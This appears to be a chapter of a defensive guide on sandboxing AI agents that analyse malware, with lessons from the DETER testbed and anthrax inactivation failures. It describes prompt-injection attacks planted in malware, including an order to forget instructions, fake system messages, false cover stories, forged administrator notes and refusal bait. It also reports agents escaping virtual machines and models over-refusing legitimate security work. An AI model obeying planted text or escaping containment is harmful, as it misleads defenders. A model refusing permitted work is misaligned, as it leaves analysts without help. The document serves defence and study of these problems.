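GQ, which Kreibich and colleagues built, controls this first contact. It is a "farm" of machines for running malware, with a gateway that can let each connection through, slow it down, block it, alter its contents, or redirect it to a server inside the farm. An analyst first runs a new sample with no outside access and sends all its traffic to an internal server that accepts everything. After studying the traffic, the analyst allows only the connections that seem necessary and harmless, and runs the sample again. A program that sends spam can then collect its instructions from the real controller, while every message it sends goes to a mailbox inside the farm.

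Allowing selected connections produces much more realistic behaviour than a simulation, but an analyst must spend time on each kind of malware and correctly judge which connections are harmless. Encrypted traffic can hide what it carries, and the attacker can tell from even a harmless request that someone is running the sample. An AI agent could draft the list of connections to allow, since it can read long traffic recordings quickly. A person should still approve the list, because the artifact's author influences what the agent reads.

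### Sharing the limits between experimenter and operator

In GQ, the analyst who studies the malware can also set the limits on it. At a shared facility such as the DETER testbed, neither the researchers nor the facility's staff can set all the limits alone, because the staff don't know which restrictions would ruin an experiment and the researchers don't know how the network works.

*A Two-Constraint Approach to Risky Cybersecurity Experiment Management*, by Wroclawski, Mirkovic and colleagues, proposes dividing the job of containment between the experimenter and the testbed's operator. The experimenter promises limits on how the experiment will behave, and the operator adds limits on its surroundings. If the experimenter can promise nothing, the operator has to assume the worst and isolate the experiment completely. The operator can allow more contact with the outside when the experimenter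 can guarantee more.

In one example, the experimenter modifies a worm to shut itself down unless it receives a signal every 30 seconds, and the testbed's operator keeps that signal from leaving the testbed. A worm that escapes therefore soon shuts down. A fast worm could still infect many machines in 30 seconds, so the experimenter can also restrict it to one message per signal. An escaped worm can then spread by only one generation.

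The second restriction is harmless if the researcher wants to know how the worm chooses its targets, but it would spoil a study of how fast the worm spreads. That study could instead confine the worm to a range of addresses that does not exist on the public internet. The researcher can tell in advance what each set of limits would keep the study from measuring.

The scheme works only if the experimenter's promises are true. Wroclawski and colleagues consider mere belief a very weak basis for relying on them. They prefer code that automatic tools have built to obey the limit, an inspection of the code, or an outside mechanism that enforces the limit. DETER planned a system that would check the promises continuously and warn the user or end the experiment if one failed. The testbed's own limits should never fail, so if one did, the operators would shut the testbed down.

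DETERLab's *Risky Experiment Support*, an instruction page for a version of the testbed that has since been replaced, shows how this worked for users. A researcher needed staff permission and declared whether the experiment used live malware, whether the malware could spread by itself, and which outside addresses it had to contact. The system then added a gateway whose firewall opened only the declared connections. DETERLab told users they would never get unlimited access. The gateway logged all forbidden traffic, and users had no administrator rights on it, which matches the rule from the worm study.

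The experimenter can guarantee much less about captured malware. It has no shutdown signal, and an analyst who adds one is no longer studying the same program. The agent's promises are also unreliable, because an instruction in its prompt not to contact the attacker's server works only while the agent believes it should obey, and the malware may contain text that persuades it otherwise. Containment therefore has to depend mainly on the operator's limits.

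The declaration is still useful. Before a run, the agent can list the addresses it expects to need and explain why, and a person can open only those connections. If the artifact then tries to reach any other address, the attempt is a finding about the artifact and a reason to review the tier.

### Virtual machines and agents skilled at attack

Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reports tests showing that an operator can't rely on an ordinary virtual machine to contain an agent skilled at cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) describes agents that escaped even hardened virtual machines when the company asked them to test its barriers.

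Tier 2's disposable virtual machine will still hold a known document with a hidden script if analysts have already established that it can't attack a hypervisor, because the document can do only what its author wrote. The danger comes from an agent with an unrestricted command line inside that virtual machine. Tier 2 therefore suits an agent limited to a short menu of commands, or one that has tried and failed to escape from the same set-up. A skilled agent that needs an unrestricted command line belongs in Tier 4.

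Tier 3 changes less because it already uses dedicated hardware. But a virtual machine on that hardware can no longer be the main barrier. The physical computer has to be expendable, and the firewall has to be on a different device.

Better virtual machines can narrow the gap. When Trail of Bits repeated the challenge with Firecracker, the lightweight hypervisor that e2b uses, the agent crashed the host but did not get out, though it might have with more time. Trail of Bits also recommends fast updates, minimal features and permissions, a time limit on the agent, active monitoring, and a fresh environment for every job. The advice on updates makes the patching delays in *AI Code Sandboxes* look more serious. Firecracker's design is little help to someone running a version more than a year old, because a capable agent can look up the flaws that later versions fixed.

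### The set-up for the example package

The agent has read all of the example package except the encrypted block. Nobody knows what the block does, so the package has to run in Tier 3. A workable setup needs four machines.

| Machine | What it does | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's machine | Runs the agent and holds the key for its model | The model and the relay |
| Relay | Passes commands in and results out, and keeps the log | The agent's machine and the test machine |
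| Test machine | Installs and runs the package | The relay and the gateway |
| Gateway | Filters and records traffic, and imitates the internet | The test machine |

The test machine is a spare computer with a fresh operating system. The operator makes it resemble the company's build server, because the package may check whether it is running on one, and adds fake cloud passwords. If the package steals them, they will appear in the traffic recording. The gateway holds copies of the ordinary Python libraries that the package needs, so that missing libraries don't cause the installation to fail. Neither the agent nor the test machine has administrator rights on the gateway or the relay.

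Before the package arrives, someone runs a harmless program from the test machine to try to connect to the internet, the company's network and the agent's machine. Every attempt should fail. This quick check guards against mistakes like the one in the scanner case, where a misconfiguration gave Anthropic's model internet access that its operators believed it didn't have.

The agent then asks the relay to install the package. Suppose the block decrypts itself and requests a file from an unfamiliar address. The gateway records the request and returns an error because it doesn't have the file. The agent reports the address and asks for permission to get the file.

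A person at the company weighs the value of the file against the chance that the download will alert the attacker. If the person approves the download, a fifth machine, with an internet connection that doesn't lead back to the company, downloads the file without opening it. Staff record the file's hash, store a master copy and load another copy onto the gateway. They then restore the test machine to its original state and run the package again. This time the gateway supplies the file, and the package continues as if it had reached the attacker's server.

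The same steps work for any further file the package requests. They may fail even for the first file, because the attacker's server might already be offline or might send the file only to machines it identifies as victims. The agent's report should then state that the package tried to download code that the company could not obtain, and give the address. That is enough reason to remove the package and change every password on the build server, even though nobody has seen the code.

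## Protecting the agent's judgement from what it reads

The four machines can contain the example package's code, but the agent still has to read the package's files, error messages and traffic recordings. A misleading comment therefore reaches the agent despite the sandbox, and it is just as effective in Tier 1, where nothing runs.

Hostile text in an artifact can affect the agent in three ways. The agent may obey it, believe something false about the artifact or about its own tools, or refuse to continue. Crude orders now mostly fail. Believable falsehoods and attempts to provoke a refusal work much more often, and malware authors have begun to use both.

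### Skynet and Gaslight

In early June 2025, someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded a half-finished piece of malware, which its author had named Skynet, to the public scanning service VirusTotal. According to Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025), the code contained an order for any AI model that read it to forget all earlier instructions and answer that there was no malware. Check Point Research made sure that its own model could do no damage if it complied, and then showed it the code. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 both ignored the order and continued the analysis. The researchers thought the order was poorly worded and expected better attempts to follow.

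Gaslight is a program for spying on Macs. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) links it with high confidence to a group aligned with North Korea. The program contains 38 fake system messages that report expired login tokens, a full disk, a lack of memory and repeated failures. They imitate the format that analysis software uses to pass material to a model. An agent that believed the messages would conclude that its session had broken down, and might stop early or give up. The analyst would then see a failed job instead of a warning, even though none of the messages contained an instruction to call the file safe.

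SentinelLABS reports no test of whether the messages fool any model, so Gaslight is evidence that attackers try this trick but little evidence of whether it works. A fairly simple defence is for the software around the model to report its own condition through a channel that the artifact can't write to. An ordinary program can also check any claim that the disk is full.

### How often planted text changes the result

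*ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) added a block of text to malicious Windows programs without changing what the programs do. The text falsely presented each program as part of a legitimate security product, which gave an innocent reason for suspicious functions such as recording the screen. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had classified 35 of the original files as malicious, but it classified 30 of them as benign when the text was added. A plain order to classify the file as benign changed none of the 35 verdicts.

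The stronger models, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, did better and never answered "benign". But GPT-5.5 Pro gave 25 of the 35 files a verdict milder than "malicious", usually "suspicious", and Claude did the same with 15. Those counts may overstate the effect, because Choi and colleagues selected the files by Gemini's original verdicts, and the other two models may have given some of them milder verdicts from the start. A milder verdict still matters, because a busy security team checks "malicious" files before "suspicious" ones.

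The same approach worked less well on 40 malicious Linux files. Gemini called 16 benign, and the other two models hardly changed their answers. Choi and colleagues explain that many of these files were botnet programs for small devices, which don't look much like a security product. The false story has to fit the program to work, so a model that checks whether it fits has some protection.

Attack logs carry the same risk, because an attacker writes part of every log entry, for example by choosing the username in a failed login. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, planted text in invented logs and gave them to GPT-4o-mini, with 120 malicious entries in each test. Direct orders never got the model to label a malicious entry benign, but a forged note from a security administrator did so for 68% of entries. When the model wrote a summary, text that imitated the end of the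 log and a final verdict made it omit or play down the attack 96% of the time. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so these percentages are probably too high for a current one. But the difference between labels and summaries should worry anyone who relies on an agent's written report, since a summary can mislead by omission.

Planted text can also change what an agent tries to do. In *When Binaries Talk Back*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) built 20 harmless programs, each containing text that suggested an unsafe action to the analyst's software. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 proposed the action in 35 of 40 cases, and in none of 40 cases with clean versions of the same programs. In a later test with 16 other programs and real reverse-engineering tools, neither model adopted the planted suggestion in any of 32 sessions. The rate evidently depends heavily on how the surrounding software presents the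 material, which operators can change.

### Warnings, filters and permissions

The easiest defence is to mark everything from the artifact as data and tell the model to distrust it. Choi and colleagues repeated their Windows test with a prompt warning that an attacker controls the names and text in a file, and Gemini's benign verdicts fell from 29 to 15 of 35. When Santos-Grueiro presented the programs' contents strictly as data, unsafe proposals fell from 35 to 15 of 40. The attacks therefore still succeeded about half as often as before, or slightly less. The effect on false alarms is unclear, because Choi and colleagues tried the warning only on malware. A more suspicious model may also flag more harmless files.

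A filter tries to remove planted instructions before the model reads them. It can do very well in a test with a fixed list of attacks and still fail against an attacker who rewrites the text after each attempt. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) automated that kind of attacker and tried it on ten defences. PIGuard, a purpose-built filter, had blocked every fixed attack on an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of attacks got through when the attacker adapted. Filters have another drawback in malware analysis, because the text they delete is evidence.

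Of the five defences that had stopped nearly all the fixed attacks on that agent, only Progent remained effective. It limits the agent to the tool calls that the user's request needs, instead of trying to recognise hostile text. Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded far more often when the user let the agent choose what to do. "List the web addresses in this file" is therefore a safer request than "look into this package and do whatever is necessary", though an agent given only narrow requests will discover less by itself.

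Santos-Grueiro tested a similar limit. The model could propose an action, but a separate program checked each proposal against a list of permitted tools, the analyst's own instructions and a cap on resources. It refused all 15 unsafe proposals that the model still made after the data was marked, so the model was misled but couldn't act on the mistake. The program also allowed all 40 legitimate requests, but only eight of them led to a satisfactory result.

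Fewer privileges can't correct a wrong verdict, however. An agent with no tools at all can still report that the example package is harmless.

### Separating the reader from the planner

A more thorough design splits the agent into two models: a planner that has the tools but never sees the artifact's text, and a reader that sees the text but has no tools and can only answer questions. Garby (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, credits this "dual-LLM" pattern to the programmer Simon Willison.

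The reader can't call a tool, even if the text it reads misleads it, but it can still give a false answer that the planner may act on. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes an assistant that answers email and has access to private notes. A hostile email makes the reader copy the notes into its answer, and the planner then sends them to the attacker while following a legitimate plan.

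CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, deals with this by tracking where each piece of information came from. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which proposes a successor, describes how it works:

1. The planner reads only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the steps and the tools for each.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
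3. If a step requires understanding untrusted text, the reader gets the text, and its answer becomes the value of a variable in the program.
4. Each value carries a label with its sources and the people who may see it.
5. Before every tool call, a written policy checks the labels and allows or denies the call.

Hostile text can change a value but can't add a step. In the email example, the label on the private notes would let the policy stop the message before it was sent.

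*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which adapts the design to teams of agents, reports that CaMeL is much more secure than three simpler defences on AgentDojo, a standard set of office tasks such as banking and messaging, with a "comparatively modest" loss of usefulness. The loss would probably be greater in malware analysis, where the steps are harder to plan in advance than those for paying a bill, because an analyst often learns the next step from the file. If the example package's encrypted block contains a second encrypted block, the planner has to write a new plan using information from a reader that the attacker may have influenced.

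One way to limit that influence is to let the reader return only fixed fields, such as yes or no, a number, or an item from a list. Garby notes that FIDES, a system similar to CaMeL, can let such small values past its policy because they can carry only limited influence, though its designers left the option off in their evaluation. The reasoning is sound for preventing data theft or strange tool calls, but much weaker for a malware verdict, because a single false "no" may be all the attacker wants.

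Fixed fields can also make the verdict less accurate. Choi (2026), in *MARS*, gave six models the same evidence about 1,195 Windows and Linux files. In one version, the model gave its verdict directly. In the other, it listed its findings, each with a category and a severity from one to five, and a formula turned those fields into a verdict. The direct verdict was more accurate with all six models, by 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points.

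The fields gave no dependable protection in return. When Choi planted instructions in the evidence, the average detection rate of three models didn't clearly change under either method. But Gemini 2.5 Flash, reporting through fixed fields, stopped flagging 28 of the 44 malicious files it had caught before, while GLM-5.2 lost none of 64. In Pandey and Bhujang's tests on attack logs, forcing the model to choose from a list reduced the average success rate of all attacks from 17.3% to 11.8%. But forged notes from an administrator succeeded 33% of the time with the list, against 15% when the data was only marked.

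Fixed fields therefore work well for sending information from a reader to a planner, but poorly for deciding whether a file is malicious. They do leave a clear record, from which Choi could later recalculate every stored verdict, even for two models that their provider had withdrawn. Such a record would help a second examiner.

### A second opinion from tools without a language model

Older detection tools only look for patterns, so they can't follow an instruction or be persuaded by a cover story. Choi's set of fixed rules gave the same verdicts with and without the planted instructions. But it caught only 50.7% of the Windows malware and none of the Linux malware, and it raised false alarms on 24% of the harmless Windows files. The set contained no rules written for Linux files, which partly explains the Linux result.

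Other changes to a file can defeat rules. When Choi removed the details that the rules look for, the rules caught nothing, while detection by the models' direct verdicts fell by ten percentage points. The cover story in the *ALIBI* experiment also caused Microsoft's Windows Defender to miss 10 of the 39 Windows files it had caught before, because the extra text changed the files enough to disrupt its pattern matching. None of the VirusTotal engines that scan files without running them had detected Gaslight when SentinelLABS published its findings.

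Rules and models tend to fail on different files, so using both is more useful than using either alone. An alarm from one should be enough to continue the examination, even if the other finds nothing. This leads to more false alarms, because each produces its own.

Several tools may agree only because they all read the same false data. Santos-Grueiro ran three reverse-engineering tools on programs with a planted string that named a capability the program didn't have. Each tool found the string and reported it in its own format. A rule that counted these reports as separate evidence accepted all 32 false claims. A stricter rule, which first grouped records that came from the same place in the file, rejected all the false claims and accepted all 32 true ones. The stricter rule depends on the software recording where in the file each finding came from, because a model can't reliably reconstruct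 this from text afterwards.

Tools without a language model are perhaps most valuable for checking a specific claim. If text in a file identifies it as a well-known company's product, Choi and colleagues would have a program verify the company's digital signature and give the model the result, so the model doesn't have to judge whether the text is convincing.

### The example package with two models

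Suppose the example package contains a comment claiming the security team's approval. The company splits the agent into a planner and a reader. The planner works from the company's request and a list of the files, which are numbered rather than named in case the attacker has put a message in the file names. The planner sends the reader four questions.

| Question for the reader | Permitted answer | Check without a language model |
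|---|---|---|
| Does any code run during installation? | Yes, no or unclear | A script lists the installation hooks |
| Where is the encrypted block? | File number, start and end | A script measures how random the bytes are |
| Which web addresses appear in readable text? | Positions in the file | A script extracts whatever is at those positions and searches the rest |
| Does any text address an AI reader? | Yes or no, with a line number | A search for common phrases; a person reads the line |

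None of the questions is about whether the security team has approved the package, because the company's own records show that. The comment may lead the reader to answer "no" to the first question, but the script would still find the installation hook, and the disagreement would go to a person. The planner never reads the comment, so the comment can't make it upload the package or skip the test in Tier 3.

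If the reader notices something that no question covers, such as a function copied from a known worm, it can describe it in a free-text note that only a human analyst sees. The analyst can also be fooled, but is much less likely to mistake a comment for an order from the employer.

Fixed fields reduce accuracy, so the company can also ask the reader for a direct verdict and pass it to the analyst. A "malicious" verdict is a reason to act, but the remaining tests should still run after a "safe" one, especially if the package contains a message to its examiner. A legitimate library has little reason to include such a message, so the attempt at manipulation is itself a finding.

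### Text that makes the agent refuse

A comment in the code might also be meant to make the model refuse to continue, rather than to convince it that the file is safe. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) describes a sample of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through public software registries. The file began with a passage about weapons, written to resemble material that AI companies train or program their systems to reject. A model that refused to continue would never report on the code underneath.

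Cohen, a researcher at the security company JFrog, gave the file to several models in the ways people normally use them. Every Claude set-up blocked it. Gemini blocked it through the API but analysed it in the chat window. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a copy of Qwen on a local machine read the whole file and identified both the malware and the trick. In some of the blocked cases, the model had already begun to describe the malicious code when a separate safety filter erased the answer, so the result depended more on the filter than on the model's ability.

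The example package could contain such a passage, because Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* reports that the campaign has expanded from the JavaScript registry to PyPI. A scanner that records "no answer" as "nothing found" would let the package through. Cohen advises treating a refusal as a missing result and sending the file to another tool or a person. Older tools are well suited to this second check, and SC Media quotes researchers who found that ordinary pattern rules and behavioural checks still work on the PyPI packages.

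Malware can also cause a refusal that its author didn't intend. In a very small test, *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused, in all six runs, to work on readable code that behaved like malware. When the code was obfuscated, Opus treated the job as forensic work and decoded all of the code. If that pattern held more widely, an agent would help with obfuscated samples but refuse readable ones, which are easier to analyse.

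### Hugging Face's blocked logs

In July 2026, responders at Hugging Face investigated what an attacking AI agent had done inside the company's systems. They first sent the agent's action log to leading models through commercial services. The log was full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The responders then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download, on their own machines.

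Analysis agents then worked through the more than 17,000 recorded events. They reconstructed the timeline, listed the passwords and keys that the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials in the log inside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before an incident.

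An open model may be less capable, and GLM-5.2 had trouble in the fast16 tests. But it seems good enough for sorting files, since its direct verdicts in Choi's experiment were right for about 96% of the files, the second-best result of the six models. A company can learn its chosen model's weaknesses in advance by testing it on old cases, including a few with planted text.

People have long complained that models refuse legitimate security work. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) examined 2,390 requests that students had made while defending computers in a national competition. The three models, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of the requests overall and 34.3% of those about malware analysis. They refused none about logs. Hugging Face's experience may differ because a question about a log is very different from thousands of lines of working attack commands.

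Models refused students more often when they said they were authorised (21.8%) than when they did not (11.6%). Students may have mentioned their authority mainly when asking for riskier things, but refusals fell to 13.7% when Campbell and colleagues removed the statement and left the task unchanged, so the statement itself seems to have increased refusals. These models are obsolete, and newer ones may handle such claims better, but GPT-6 Astra's results in the tests by Spence and colleagues showed that refusals are still a problem.

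### The case for safeguards, and vetted access

Providers have a good reason to block this material. An analyst and a criminal may use identical words to ask how a piece of malware steals passwords, and the provider sees only those words. Anyone can claim to be a security researcher, and Campbell and colleagues suspect models learned to treat such claims as suspicious because attackers so often make them. Even Cohen, whose sample used a safeguard against its users, thinks a chatbot should usually decline to guide a stranger through live malware, and Hugging Face states that its experience is no argument against safety measures.

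Critics argue that safeguards on hosted models mainly burden defenders, because attackers can use open models that have none. This is true for tasks that open models can do. If the best hosted models can do considerably more, their safeguards also keep those extra capabilities from attackers, and part of the burden on defenders results from this.

Providers have responded by checking who the user is before the conversation starts. Under OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026, people and companies that do defensive work can verify their identity to get fewer refusals. In April 2026, Anthropic held Claude Mythos Preview back from general release but gave selected organisations access for defensive work. Checking identity beforehand is better than relying on a claim in the prompt, because the artifact can't imitate proof that is kept outside the conversation.

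High-containment laboratories also vet their staff. In the United States, the FBI checks everyone who will have access to pathogens on the government's "select agents" list, and the approval lasts at most three years. For the most dangerous pathogens, the laboratory must also assess each person's suitability and keep reassessing it. Checking individuals is stricter than approving a company and letting it decide who uses its account.

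In a laboratory, however, vetting adds to the physical barriers, so an approved scientist still wears the suit and works behind the airlock. Approval for vetted access to a model removes a barrier. Anyone who steals an approved account gets the less restricted model, and the intruder at Hugging Face did steal credentials. It is harder to enter a laboratory under someone else's name, particularly when colleagues are watching.

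Vetting the analyst does not make the artifact any safer. A model that rarely refuses is useful for studying an attack, but it is also more likely to carry one out if the example package misleads it. An operator who gets vetted access to such a model should therefore reassess the tier, as after any other change of model, and may have to move the same package from Tier 3 to Tier 4.

Small companies and volunteers who maintain free software may find it hard to qualify for vetted access, or may apply only once an attack has started. Biology offers a partial solution. Few hospitals have a maximum-containment laboratory, and the rest send dangerous samples to one elsewhere. The owner of the example package could similarly send it to a security company with vetted access, if the two first agree on what the company may keep and whom it may tell.

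## Releasing results and clearing the workspace

The sandbox, the gateway and the separate machines contain the material being examined, but the examination is useless unless its results can be released. The owners of the example package need at least a verdict, and will probably also want the addresses the package contacts and perhaps some of its code. Each kind of output can do harm in a different way.

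| What leaves | How it can do harm |
|---|---|
| Verdict | If the artifact misled the agent, people may install malware or delete something they need |
| Indicators, such as addresses and hashes that help others recognise the malware | An attacker can plant a legitimate service's address in the code, and defenders who copy the list will block that service |
| Extracted code | It can run if someone opens it on an ordinary computer |
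| Logs and traffic recordings | They may contain stolen passwords, pieces of the malware, or text aimed at the next AI model that reads them |
| The agent's notes and memory | They can carry a false belief or a planted instruction into the next case |

### DETER's six phases

In their 2007 plan for the DETER testbed, Ostrenga and colleagues divide an experiment into six phases and make releasing results a separate step. A control system outside the experiment determines when the malware becomes available and when results can leave.

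- Phase 0, set-up: The researcher builds the experiment and tests it without malware. Staff load the malware, normally encrypted, onto a special archive machine.
- Phase 1, containment: A firewall closes around the experiment. Only a remote-desktop session can cross it, with keystrokes and mouse movements going in and screen images coming out.
- Phase 2, unlocking: The control system switches on the disk that holds the malware, or allows the archive machine to decrypt it.
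- Phase 3, running: The researcher releases the malware, watches it through the remote desktop and saves any results to an external drive or a disc.
- Phase 4, wiping: The control system turns the archive machine off, restarts all the others and overwrites their disks with zeros.
- Phase 5, extraction: The archive machine starts again from a clean system image, alone behind the firewall. A virus scanner checks and cleans the files the researcher wants. The external drive then goes off, and the firewall lets the cleaned files through.

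The machines that ran the malware are blank before any file leaves, so an error in phase 5 can involve only one machine and one drive. The plan includes a panic button that disconnects the experiment. Ostrenga and colleagues report that DETER had lost isolation only when people were modifying the testbed's control software, for example to add a feature. An operator should therefore avoid updating the release software during an examination.

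### Why the automatic exit needs a known sample

Before an experiment, DETER's staff would scan the malware on an isolated computer. If the scanner failed to detect it, the experiment could not go ahead, because staff could not rely on that scanner in phase 5 to show that the results were free of the malware. Ostrenga and colleagues therefore limited automatic release to results from experiments on malware that scanners already recognise. They considered it very difficult to automate release safely for other experiments.

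Agents are most useful for files that no scanner recognises, and those files can't use DETER's automatic exit. The example package would fail the first scan because no security vendor has a record of it.

After studying the package, the agent can write a detection rule for it. Staff can check that the rule finds the original package, then use it to scan everything leaving the workspace. The rule covers only what the agent noticed, so if the package also created a second program that the agent missed, the rule would probably miss it too.

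### Dead samples that were still alive

Biologists have a similar problem with inactivation, which means treating a pathogen so that it can no longer cause disease but is still useful for research. They then have to show that the treatment worked.

On 22 May 2015, a private company told the CDC that it had found live anthrax spores in a shipment that should have contained only dead ones. The shipment came from Dugway Proving Ground, an army site in Utah that killed anthrax with gamma radiation and supplied it to other laboratories. The U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015) found that Dugway had prepared 86 lots since 2004 and issued a "death certificate" for each after a test found nothing alive. When staff used a newer method to retest the 33 lots Dugway still had, 17 contained live spores. Samples from those 17 lots had gone to 194 laboratories in all 50 states and nine foreign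 countries. The US Government Accountability Office's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) counts 575 shipments.

Irradiation had failed to kill all the anthrax spores, but a Pentagon review considered it more important that the test had failed to detect the survivors. CIDRAP's *Poor inactivation, testing blamed for DoD anthrax errors* reports that Dugway tested only 5% of each sample, the smallest share among the four military laboratories that handled anthrax. If ten live spores remained in a sample, testing 5% of it would miss all ten about 60% of the time, even if every live spore in the tested portion grew. Testing half the sample would miss them about once in a thousand times. Dugway also tested soon after irradiation, when damaged spores may grow too slowly to show up.

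When a test did find live spores, staff irradiated the sample again and retested it until it passed. GAO found that these repeated failures never led Dugway to review its method. The U.S. Army investigators also found that some staff had manipulated or carelessly prepared the documents behind the death certificates, but could not identify a single cause of the shipments. Spores may be able to repair themselves after irradiation, but nobody had studied this properly.

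In the other well-known case, the CDC may have exposed its own staff to live anthrax, though it later judged this extremely unlikely. In June 2014, a scientist in a BSL-3 laboratory tried to kill anthrax with a chemical method borrowed from colleagues who worked with *Brucella*. Unlike *Brucella*, anthrax forms spores, which are much harder to kill. The scientist put some of the treated material on growth plates, saw no growth after 24 hours and moved the rest to laboratories with less protection, although the colleagues had waited 48 hours (CDC, 2014). The mistake was discovered only because the scientist had trouble opening the door of the autoclave, where the plates should have gone next, and put them back in the incubator. A week later, anthrax had grown on one of them.

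Up to 70 people may have been exposed, and none became ill. The samples that left had spent 24 hours in the chemicals, compared with ten minutes for the material on the plates, so they were probably almost free of live spores. In a later experiment, 50,000 spores went through the 24-hour treatment and only four colonies grew.

The same laboratory had sent out live anthrax in 2006 and tightened its rules afterwards. But the new rules covered only DNA extracted from bacteria, so they did not apply to the 2014 samples, which were protein extracts. A malware laboratory could easily make the same mistake by checking every extracted file but forgetting to check the agent's chat transcript.

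GAO identified 21 inactivation failures in American laboratories from 2003 to 2015. The responsible regulator had initially listed ten of them. One university skipped the final test because staff had done the procedure "thousands of times" without a problem, and then a heating block failed to reach the right temperature. None of the 21 failures caused an infection, but in China in 2004, two researchers caught SARS from badly inactivated samples and passed it on, and one person died.

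### What changed in the laboratories

The CDC stopped all biological material from leaving its high-containment laboratories in July 2014 while it reviewed its procedures. The Defense Department stopped shipping inactivated anthrax a year later, and new federal rules followed in 2017. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Guidance on the Inactivation or Removal of Select Agents and Toxins* states that nobody can guarantee complete inactivation, and asks laboratories to make the remaining risk as low as possible for the intended use.

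A laboratory now has to validate its inactivation method on its own premises, even if the method is already published. The Federal Select Agent Program requires controls, including positive controls, which are samples known to be alive that show whether the test can detect live material. Every inactivated sample needs a certificate, and according to the program's *FAQ*, a copy has to accompany any sample sent to another institution. The laboratory must immediately report any failure discovered after a sample has moved.

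The American biosafety manual added advice on tracking inactivated samples in 2020, as GAO had recommended. The Dugway case had shown the need for this, because the Defense Department took several months to find out where all the live anthrax had gone. The regulator's reporting form has listed "inactivation failure" as a type of incident since 2017. Nobody knows whether failures have become rarer, because GAO could find no record of how often laboratories inactivate pathogens.

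### Where the comparison with files ends

Dugway could not test a whole sample without using it up, but a malware laboratory can copy a file exactly and scan every byte as often as it likes, so it doesn't have to judge the whole from a 5% portion. The laboratory can still make the CDC's mistake of relying on a test that doesn't suit the hazard. It can also repeat Dugway's mistake of redoing the treatment until the test passed. If an agent keeps editing a file until the scanner stops raising an alarm, the result may only be malware that the scanner can't detect.

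Building a new output from a few simple facts is safer than cleaning an old one. A defender who needs a web address from a malicious file can receive it as newly typed text, with no part of the original file attached. Biologists rarely have this option. A researcher who needs anthrax proteins, for example, has to receive material from the actual bacterium.

In other ways, a harmful file is worse than the live spores from Dugway. The spores were few, and the U.S. Army investigators concluded that they posed no risk to the public, but one complete copy of a computer worm can be enough to start an outbreak. Recipients can also copy a file endlessly. If the laboratory knows whom to warn, they can use the file's hash to search for unaltered copies. Every release therefore needs a record of the file's hash, the checks it passed, the person who approved it and everyone who received it.

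### Release rules for each tier

The following rules extend the illustrative tiers. Each tier keeps the checks of the one below.

| Tier | What may leave | Check before release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixed fields for the verdict, hashes and addresses | A program recalculates every hash and confirms that every address appears in the artifact |
| 2 | Logs, converted to plain text | A scanner that has already detected this sample scans each file |
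| 3 | The agent's written report; extracted code only if encrypted and sent to a named recipient with similar containment | An analyst reads everything; a clean scan is not enough |
| 4 | Only items that a named person has approved one by one | The person inspects each item inside containment, and it leaves on paper or a new write-once disc |

Fixed fields need checking because they can carry hidden information. For example, the field for a SHA-256 hash has room for a 32-character password. A program that recalculates the hash from the sealed file would detect the substitution.

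The release check needs a positive control too. The operator has already put fake cloud passwords on the test machine, and can submit a trial report that contains one. If the check lets the report through, it isn't ready for use. Blocking the report shows only that the check can find a password in plain form, and an agent or malware could disguise one.

In Tier 3, the person who reads the report should compare it with the log, because a false statement can pass every technical check. Tier 4 also needs rules for printouts. Reviewers of Calgary's virus laboratory objected to them, since anyone can retype printed code. Aycock and Barker allowed printouts because they helped students find errors, but the pages had to stay in the room. Students put unwanted pages through a slot in a locked filing cabinet, and staff later shredded them.

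### Clearing the machines and the agent's memory

DETER's plan is to wipe the firewall and every other machine in the experiment except the archive machine, then scan the wiped machines before anyone else can use them. Aycock and Barker report that when Calgary's course ended, staff wiped all the hard drives to a Canadian police standard and also cleared the printer's memory.

In Tier 2, the operator can delete the virtual machine and start the next case from a clean image. In Tier 3, the operator needs to fully wipe the dedicated computer and install fresh firmware. If the operator can't verify the firmware, the computer should stay in Tier 3 or be destroyed. The operator needs to erase solid-state drives with their built-in erase function, since ordinary overwriting can miss spare areas. Encrypting the drive from the start gives further protection, because destroying the only key makes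 any leftover data unreadable.

A line from the example package could survive in the conversation, the agent's working notes, its summaries of earlier steps, or the long-term memory that some agents consult in later cases. The language model itself doesn't need wiping, because reading a file doesn't alter it. But a hosted model's provider may keep a copy of the conversation, so before sending anything sensitive, the operator should settle how long the provider will keep that copy.

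The simplest rule is for the agent to start every case with an empty memory. This loses useful lessons, such as how a particular malware family hides its addresses. An analyst can record these lessons in their own words in a shared guide, which is safer than letting the agent choose what to remember after it has read hostile text.

### Wiping for safety, keeping for evidence

In phase 4, DETER's plan erases whatever the researcher has not saved to the external drive. This favours the machine's next user, who wants nothing left on it, over an investigator who wants to keep everything. Erasing unsaved data is reasonable for a planned experiment with known malware, but with an unknown artifact nobody can tell in advance which traces will matter.

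Before wiping a test machine in Tier 3 or 4, the operator should copy its memory and entire disk, check the hashes, encrypt the copies and store them offline with the sealed original. The agent's conversation and notes should go there too, where no later agent will load them. The wipe can begin once someone has confirmed that the copies open.

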